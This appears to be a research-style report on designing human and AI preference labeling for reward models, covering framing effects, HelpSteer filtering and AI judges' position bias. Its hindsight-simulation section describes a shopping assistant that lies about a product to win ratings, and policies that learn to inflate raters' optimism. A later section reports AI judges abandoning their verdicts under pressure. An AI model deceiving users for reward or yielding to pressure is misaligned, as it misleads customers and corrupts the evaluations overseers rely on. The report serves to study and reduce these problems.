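The table lists the main options. Most of the reward-model results come from RewardBench, which tests general accuracy. A gain there means the design made the labels more useful, but not necessarily that it removed a framing effect.

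| Design | What it targets | Extra cost | Better human labels? | Better reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced order | Order effects | Almost none | Yes, on average | Not shown |
| Neutral or specific question | Wording effects | Drafting and a pilot | Mixed | Some evidence, from a driving game |
| A question for each quality | Content cues | More time per pair | Not shown | No gain in one test |
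| Scoring before comparing | Attention to small contrasts | Two more judgments per pair | Not shown | Gain in one test |
| Allowing ties | Forced guesses | Fewer usable labels | Not shown | Not shown |
| Strength of preference | Weak labels that count too much | A few seconds per pair | Identifies steadier labels | Gain in one test |
| Written reasons | Careless choices | A sentence or two per label | Not shown | Loss in one test |
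| Several raters per pair | Individual mistakes | Multiplies the labeling bill | Yes, for mistakes that raters don't share | Gain in one test |
| Repeated or reworded items | Nothing directly; they measure instability | About 5% more labels for each kind of check | Not shown | Not shown |
| Rater training | Misunderstood tasks | Weeks of calibration | Changes them | Mixed, from a driving game |
| Showing consequences | Persuasive but false claims | A simulation or fact-check | Changes ratings | Better policies, from simulated labels |

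### Order, wording and separate questions

When several people judge the same pair, it's best to randomize the order of the responses separately for each rater, which takes almost no extra work. If they all see response A first, the order effect stays in that pair's majority label.

The interface in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) randomizes which answer appears on the left and hides vote counts, timestamps and the author's identity, which raters might otherwise treat as clues about quality. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) recorded which response came first and where each comparison fell in a session of 20, to estimate the effects of order and time on task. Public preference datasets would be more useful if they included both.

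A developer who wants raters' own views can word the question neutrally. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this in a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person. Raters chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions avoided suggesting that more personalization was better. If the developer instead wants raters to apply a policy, specific wording is more suitable. Under NVIDIA's guidelines for the HelpSteer datasets, for example, raters should favor the response that points out a false premise in the question.

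Careful drafting doesn't guarantee that a question will have the intended effect. In the driving game, only one of four reworded questions shifted people's choices as the researchers had planned. Pollsters test for this by giving random halves of a sample different wordings, as Rugg did in 1941, and a developer can do the same in a pilot.

Asking raters about each quality separately might keep their liking for headings or a friendly tone from affecting their judgment of the content. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), subject experts saw three responses side by side and picked a favorite for content, for formatting and presentation, and overall. The researchers designed the questions to take less than five minutes per query.

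People can't always judge one quality without being influenced by another. When Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, the workers missed more of them in assertive responses. In hate-speech labeling, how two questions were arranged on screen changed the answers to both. Scoring qualities separately also brought no gain in a test by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues. A reward model trained on five qualities scored 92.4 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for one trained on helpfulness alone.

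Lambert's RLHF Book raises the possibility, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, that the person who wrote a prompt shouldn't judge the responses, because people may favor responses that agree with them. Using a separate judge is hard to arrange for conversations of several turns, which have to continue in real time.

### Scores, ties and strength of preference

When raters see two responses together, small contrasts may seem more important than they are. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports this for AI judges, whose comparisons amplified differences in tone and style that often didn't matter. Scoring each response on its own first could give human raters a reference point before they compare the two.

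Comparisons can also produce more accurate rankings than scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged sets of 50 paintings by comparing them and by scoring them. Rankings built from the comparisons correctly separated paintings of high, medium and low quality 92% of the time, versus 86% for rankings built from the scores. This doesn't prove that comparisons reduce bias, because a consistent preference for gilt frames could also lead experts to separate paintings more reliably.

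Collecting both preferences and helpfulness scores seems worthwhile. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on preferences, and it scored 92.7 on RewardBench. When they started from a model already trained on helpfulness scores, the same method reached 93.7.

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first score each response on requirements such as factual grounding and safety, then compare responses for overall quality. They see retrieved reference notes, which should help them catch false claims. However, they also see the policy's own analysis of what the user wanted, which could steer them toward its interpretation.

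Whether developers should allow ties depends on what raters do when they have no preference. NVIDIA left out the tie option to keep raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences. But raters who are forced to choose may do so for an irrelevant reason. If two responses are equally good and raters add 0.4 points for a confident tone, a forced choice gives the confident one 60% of the labels. With a tie option, some raters would express no preference, and fewer labels would come from tone alone. Allowing ties usually leaves less data, because developers tend to discard them. People called a tie in about 31% of the comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected.

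A strength scale is a compromise, because raters can choose a response and still say that the difference is slight. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used this information by multiplying each pair's loss by its strength, m:

loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A "much better" label (m = 3) then counts as much as three "slightly better" labels (m = 1). This weighting raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7 for models trained from scratch and from 92.7 to 93.7 for models that started from helpfulness scores. Requiring the gap between the two responses' scores to exceed m instead gave little or no improvement.

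Other evidence suggests that strong labels are more consistent. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) withheld one rater's judgment at a time from HelpSteer3-Preference. Among pairs on which the remaining raters agreed, the stronger the preference, the more likely the withheld rater was to have chosen the same response. In Memory-Aware Reward Modeling, "slightly better" judgments were also less likely to stay the same when the comparison was repeated after three days.

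Counting weak preferences less should limit framing effects that tip close comparisons, but it won't help with a bias that produces strong preferences. If raters are sure that the more confidently worded response is much better, the scaled loss triples the weight of that mistake.

### HelpSteer2-Preference, a documented procedure

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference shows how several of these choices fit together. A data vendor, Scale AI, gave each prompt and its two responses to three to five raters. Each rater worked through the same steps:

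1. Score each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
2. Choose one of seven options. Six say which response is better and whether it is slightly better, better or much better. The seventh says that neither response is valid.
3. Write a reason for the choice.

The researchers coded the six preferences from −3 to 3, with no zero. For each task they kept the three judgments closest to one another, and they removed the 10% of tasks where even those three differed by more than two points. They averaged the three judgments and rounded to the nearest whole number. They also left out the 22% of remaining tasks where the result was zero, which left 7,118 pairs for training.

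NVIDIA's guidelines deliberately favored some content cues. NVIDIA told raters to put instruction-following first and correctness second, but to prefer the better-formatted response if the prompt didn't ask for a particular format. A major difference in readability and formatting was enough to rate a response "much better". When everything else was tied, raters were to choose the shorter answer. A reward model trained on these labels may favor formatting because the raters followed their instructions, so using more careful raters wouldn't change that. Whether it is a problem depends on whether NVIDIA chose the right cues to favor.

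HelpSteer3-Preference kept the basic design but changed many details. Wang, Zeng and colleagues recruited specialists, requiring a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for tasks in other languages. Raters could search the web but couldn't use AI tools. The guidelines asked raters to explain each preference in 10 to 50 words and made formatting part of clarity, which ranked below helpfulness and correctness.

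They also tied the strength of a preference to the gap between the two helpfulness scores. A gap of up to one point meant "slightly better", one to two points meant "better", and two or more meant "much better". This makes raters' answers more consistent, but a developer can no longer treat the match between scores and preferences as independent evidence that both are right.

The new guidelines show how easily differences in wording can arise. A passage on priorities says that raters may use length to choose between two otherwise tied responses. A later passage says they should slightly prefer the shorter one. A rater who remembers only the earlier passage could reasonably pick the longer response every time.

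Reward models trained on the new data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, and 73.7% on JudgeBench. The researchers report that both scores are about ten percentage points above the best earlier results. The new dataset is also more than four times as large and covers more subjects, so these scores can't show which change in procedure helped.

NVIDIA published much more about its procedure than most developers do. OpenAI released the instructions for InstructGPT, and Lambert describes such documents as intricate, with extensive corner cases and priorities. For most datasets, though, outsiders can't check the exact question raters were asked, the order of the responses or the examples used to train raters. They would need these details to look for framing effects.

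### Why filtering raises agreement

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.489 for the raw preferences, 0.843 after they kept the closest three judgments and removed tasks with a wide spread, and 0.878 after they also removed tasks that averaged to zero. They concluded that removing outliers effectively improves agreement.

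Agreement after filtering is almost certain to be high, because the procedure removes disagreement. Suppose three raters choose among the six preferences at random, so their kappa is zero. The filter removes the 72% of tasks in which their scores differ by more than two points. In nearly all the remaining tasks, the three raters favor the same side, because −1 and 1 are the only scores from opposite sides that are close enough to pass. The filter then drops the trios that mix −1 and 1 as ties. Kappa for the tasks that are left is between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on whether the calculation treats −1 and 1 as one step apart or two.

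With five random raters, the filter wouldn't remove any task for too wide a spread, because at least three raters must be on the same side, and scores on one side can't differ by more than two points.

The raw kappa of 0.489 shows that NVIDIA's raters weren't answering at random, and it is the number to use when judging how much they agreed. The 0.890 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference was calculated on filtered data, so it can't show that specialists agree more than other raters do.

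The filter may also discard the score of the one rater who resisted a shared bias. For example, four raters might like a confident answer and score it 2, 2, 2 and 1, while a fifth looks up its central claim, finds it false and scores it −3. The filter would keep the three 2s and record the confident answer as better, and removing outlying scores in this way raises kappa across the dataset.

Rater disagreement can be more useful as information than as a reason to delete a task. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement between raters as a sign of how strong a preference was. On MultiPref, a human preference dataset, this raised the RewardBench score by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Response times didn't work as a substitute, possibly because raters were also filling in reasons and other ratings. Like the filter, though, this method gives extra influence to any bias all raters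 share.

### Written reasons, repeated items and training

Having to justify a choice might make people think harder about it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons their raters gave. About 78% of the reasons related to helpfulness and 61% to correctness, while only 6% related to stylistic qualities such as friendliness and 1% to agreement with the prompt. They took this as a sign that the guidelines had kept raters focused on substance.

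But people are often wrong about what influenced them. The shoppers who favored the right-most stockings never mentioned position, and many of Wu's participants justified a response they hadn't chosen. A rater swayed by confident wording would probably write that the answer was accurate.

Training on the reasons didn't help either. A model trained to write a reason and then name the better response scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for one trained only to name the better response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed structure.

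Raters' written reasons are probably more useful for finding problems. A few HelpSteer2-Preference raters wrote that the two responses were equal, although the form had made them pick one. In the example with the false claim, the developer would learn from the fifth rater's explanation that the outlier was right.

Repeating items directly measures how unstable a rater's answers are. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* summarizes a 2026 task force report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which distinguishes between the reliability and sensitivity of an AI labeling system. Reliability is whether the system gives the same answer under the same conditions, and sensitivity is whether its answer changes when the task is reasonably altered. The distinction applies equally well to people. Repeating items unchanged tests a rater's reliability and provides the baseline needed for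 any test of order or wording.

These checks need a reasonable number of items. If 68% of choices stay the same, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 75 repeats and about 4 points with 500.

Training helps when raters have misunderstood the task. For the original HelpSteer dataset, raters took a course and did preliminary assignments, and only those who passed joined the project. Lambert describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000 in which the first weeks go largely to calibration. The developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches.

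The driving game showed that training can override people's own preferences, since some people followed the rule they had learned despite disagreeing with it. Screening has a similar weakness, because if the developer's example answers all favor long responses, the people who pass will favor them too and will agree with one another.

### Showing consequences before asking

A rater who reads a recommendation has to guess whether following it would turn out well, and the recommendation can distort that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), in which raters see the result of following the recommendation before they rate it.

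Their main example is a shopping assistant. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. The assistant can see the full specifications, but the customer has to ask about them. If the assistant falsely says that one of the televisions has 8K resolution, the customer may buy it and leave satisfied. A rating collected at that moment rewards the lie. With hindsight, the customer gives the rating after learning whether the television has 8K resolution.

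Liang and colleagues also give a more general argument for the method. In ordinary RLHF, a policy can raise its reward by making raters too optimistic about what will happen. If a simulation supplies the outcome without drawing on what the policy said, creating false optimism doesn't raise the reward. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, as long as the policy can't influence its errors.

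Liang and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, in place of human raters. It played the customer, made a purchase and chose between two assistants. They collected 10,000 training pairs with immediate choices and another 10,000 with choices made in hindsight, and trained policies on each set. As training progressed, simulated satisfaction rose with both kinds of data, but the value customers actually got from their purchases fell with immediate choices and rose with hindsight choices.

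Two hundred people then tested the trained models, each interacting with one. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 both before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who bought nothing received no further information.

| | Trained on immediate choices | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
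| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, but hindsight ratings revealed a large difference in quality. This is good evidence that showing people the consequences changes what they report. The training labels came from an AI, though, so the study doesn't show that a policy trained on people's hindsight ratings would improve as much.

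Hindsight works best when a result is easy to check, such as a product's specifications or whether code runs. It helps less with a letter of condolence or a question about politics. Someone also has to describe the outcome, and the description can introduce another framing effect. Raters may judge the same outcome differently if a simulation describes it as 200 people saved rather than 400 deaths.

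### Order effects in AI judges

Replacing human raters with language models would remove some human limitations, such as fatigue, but language models also have order effects, which vary greatly between models.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges by showing them each pair of responses in both orders. A judge with no order effect would choose the first response 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points from that rate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points from it. Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points from it, choosing the response in one position about 69% of the time. Reasoning models and the strongest general models tended to do better. Three newer reasoning judges were expected to be within five points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was, at 3.8. If position caused the whole gap between first and second responses in HelpSteer2-Preference, its human raters would be about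 3.3 points from 50%, excluding ties.

Order effects can also run in different directions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three AI judges compared summaries in both orders. When a judge chose the same slot both times, it was the second slot in 794 of 795 cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 273 of 300 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 of 106 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in more than 150,000 evaluations that a single judge can favor different slots on different tasks.

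*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions, the opposite of its lean in BayesJudge. This result is hard to interpret because the paper uses "A" both for the response shown first and for a particular response whose position varied from trial to trial. If the count refers to the particular response, the judge may have favored those answers for their content rather than their position.

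As with people, order matters most when responses are close in quality. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared a stronger model with a clearly weaker one, and the same model won all ten reruns in both orders. Individual verdicts still changed between identical reruns, even with the judge's randomness set to zero.

The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and discard the verdict if it changes, which doubles the work. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four judges' original verdicts matched the reference answer on 47–51% of pairs where swapping the order changed the verdict, and on 60–69% of the others. A figure near 50% is expected when verdicts flip, because exactly one of the two orders gives the right answer. More worryingly, consistent verdicts were still wrong 31–40% of the time. The paper also describes simple classifiers trained on the judges' internal activity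 to predict flips from a single run, which could reduce the need for a second run.

Order effects are easier to remove with an AI judge than with a human rater. An AI judge can compare the same pair in both orders with no memory of its earlier verdict, and statistical methods such as the one by Cai and colleagues can estimate any remaining order bias.

### Wording and task design in AI judges

Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to judge each of 29 pairs, deliberately close in quality, 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair, and it took 11 repetitions for a majority vote to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time. Rewriting the judging instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Some of those changes were probably random, because close verdicts could also flip if the test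 were repeated with identical instructions.

The AI judges also picked winners when their own average scores for the two sets of responses differed by no more than a few tenths of a point on a ten-point scale. A forced choice can make a weak preference look firm, whether the rater is an AI or a human.

Reliable but Design-Sensitive tested larger changes to the task. Seven language models labeled the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment under 12 designs, which varied whether a model judged hate speech and offensive language together, whether it received tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether it reported its confidence. A model's labels agreed with a median kappa of 0.91 when it repeated the same design, but only 0.76 when the design changed.

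The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. The designs that didn't ask for confidence can be roughly compared with the five layouts that people used. Across designs, the share labeled as hate speech had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points for the models and 2.7 for people. For offensive language, the standard deviations were 4.6 and 3.3.

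A pilot with human raters may not show how a model will respond. Asking about both categories together lowered people's use of the offensive-language label by 6.0 percentage points but raised the models' use of it by 2.7 points. Asking for a confidence score also changed the labels, and the scores poorly predicted which labels would change under another design. The study kept the wording constant and didn't train a model on the labels, so it can't show whether the differences would carry over to a reward model.

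### Telling AI judges that they chose the other response

Wu also adapted the swap experiment for AI judges. Fifteen language models each compared 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. The next message told the model it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim in 1.5% of trials or fewer. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%, and models were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak.

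These results look much better than those for people, who failed to object to 91% of swaps, but the two tests weren't equivalent. The models could still read both responses and their own earlier answer, while people saw only the substituted response.

Wu tested how much the models relied on their earlier explanations by having them give only the letter of their choice. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models. The largest rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. The surge from near zero to over 50% described in the paper's abstract applies to that model, not to AI judges in general. Six models almost always caught the mistake with or without their explanations.

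Pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message correctly stated the model's choice but pressed the model to change it. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median rate of changing the choice was 91.4%.

If a system records only an AI judge's first verdict, the judge never sees either message. The risk is greater when a developer asks follow-up questions or has several models debate a verdict, since a question meant as a check could act as pressure. Most of the models kept their choices after calm corrections, so those results don't support Wu's broad conclusion that AI judges offer no remedy for unstable human preferences.

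The more basic problem with using one AI judge is that it applies the same biases to every pair. If it labels 40,000 pairs and favors bulleted lists, that preference will affect labels across the whole dataset. Human raters also share some biases, but they differ in others.

### A small protocol

The steps below would suit a team collecting a few thousand preference pairs. "Tested" means an experiment has shown that the step improves labels or reward models, though usually not that it reduces framing effects.

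| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Decide whether raters should apply a policy, report a fact or give their own view, and write one question that says so. | Survey practice |
| In a pilot, give random halves of the raters two reasonable wordings of the question with the same pairs. | Survey practice |
| Randomize the order for each rater, record it and hide which model wrote each response. | Arithmetic for order; survey practice for the rest |
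| Have raters score each response, then say which is better and by how much. | Tested on RewardBench |
| Include a tie option, and keep the ties even if training won't use them. | Judgment; not tested |
| Where a claim or result can be checked, show raters the answer before they choose. | Partly tested: it changed people's ratings, and it improved policies trained on simulated ratings |
| Use at least three raters per pair, and report their agreement before any filtering. | Several raters: tested. Reporting: survey practice |
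| Read the outliers' reasons before discarding their labels. | Judgment; not tested |
| Repeat 5% of judgments unchanged, and another 5% with the order reversed or the question reworded. | Survey practice |
| If an AI judge supplies some labels, run it in both orders and under at least two task designs. | Tested as a way to detect unstable labels |
| Publish the question, the instructions and the recorded order with the data. | Survey practice |

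Labeling 2,000 pairs with three raters each, at 50 cents a judgment, would cost $3,000, and the repeated items would add $300. A pilot large enough to detect a five-point shift between two wordings would add about $1,600. Scoring both responses takes longer than choosing between them, so each judgment would probably cost more than 50 cents.
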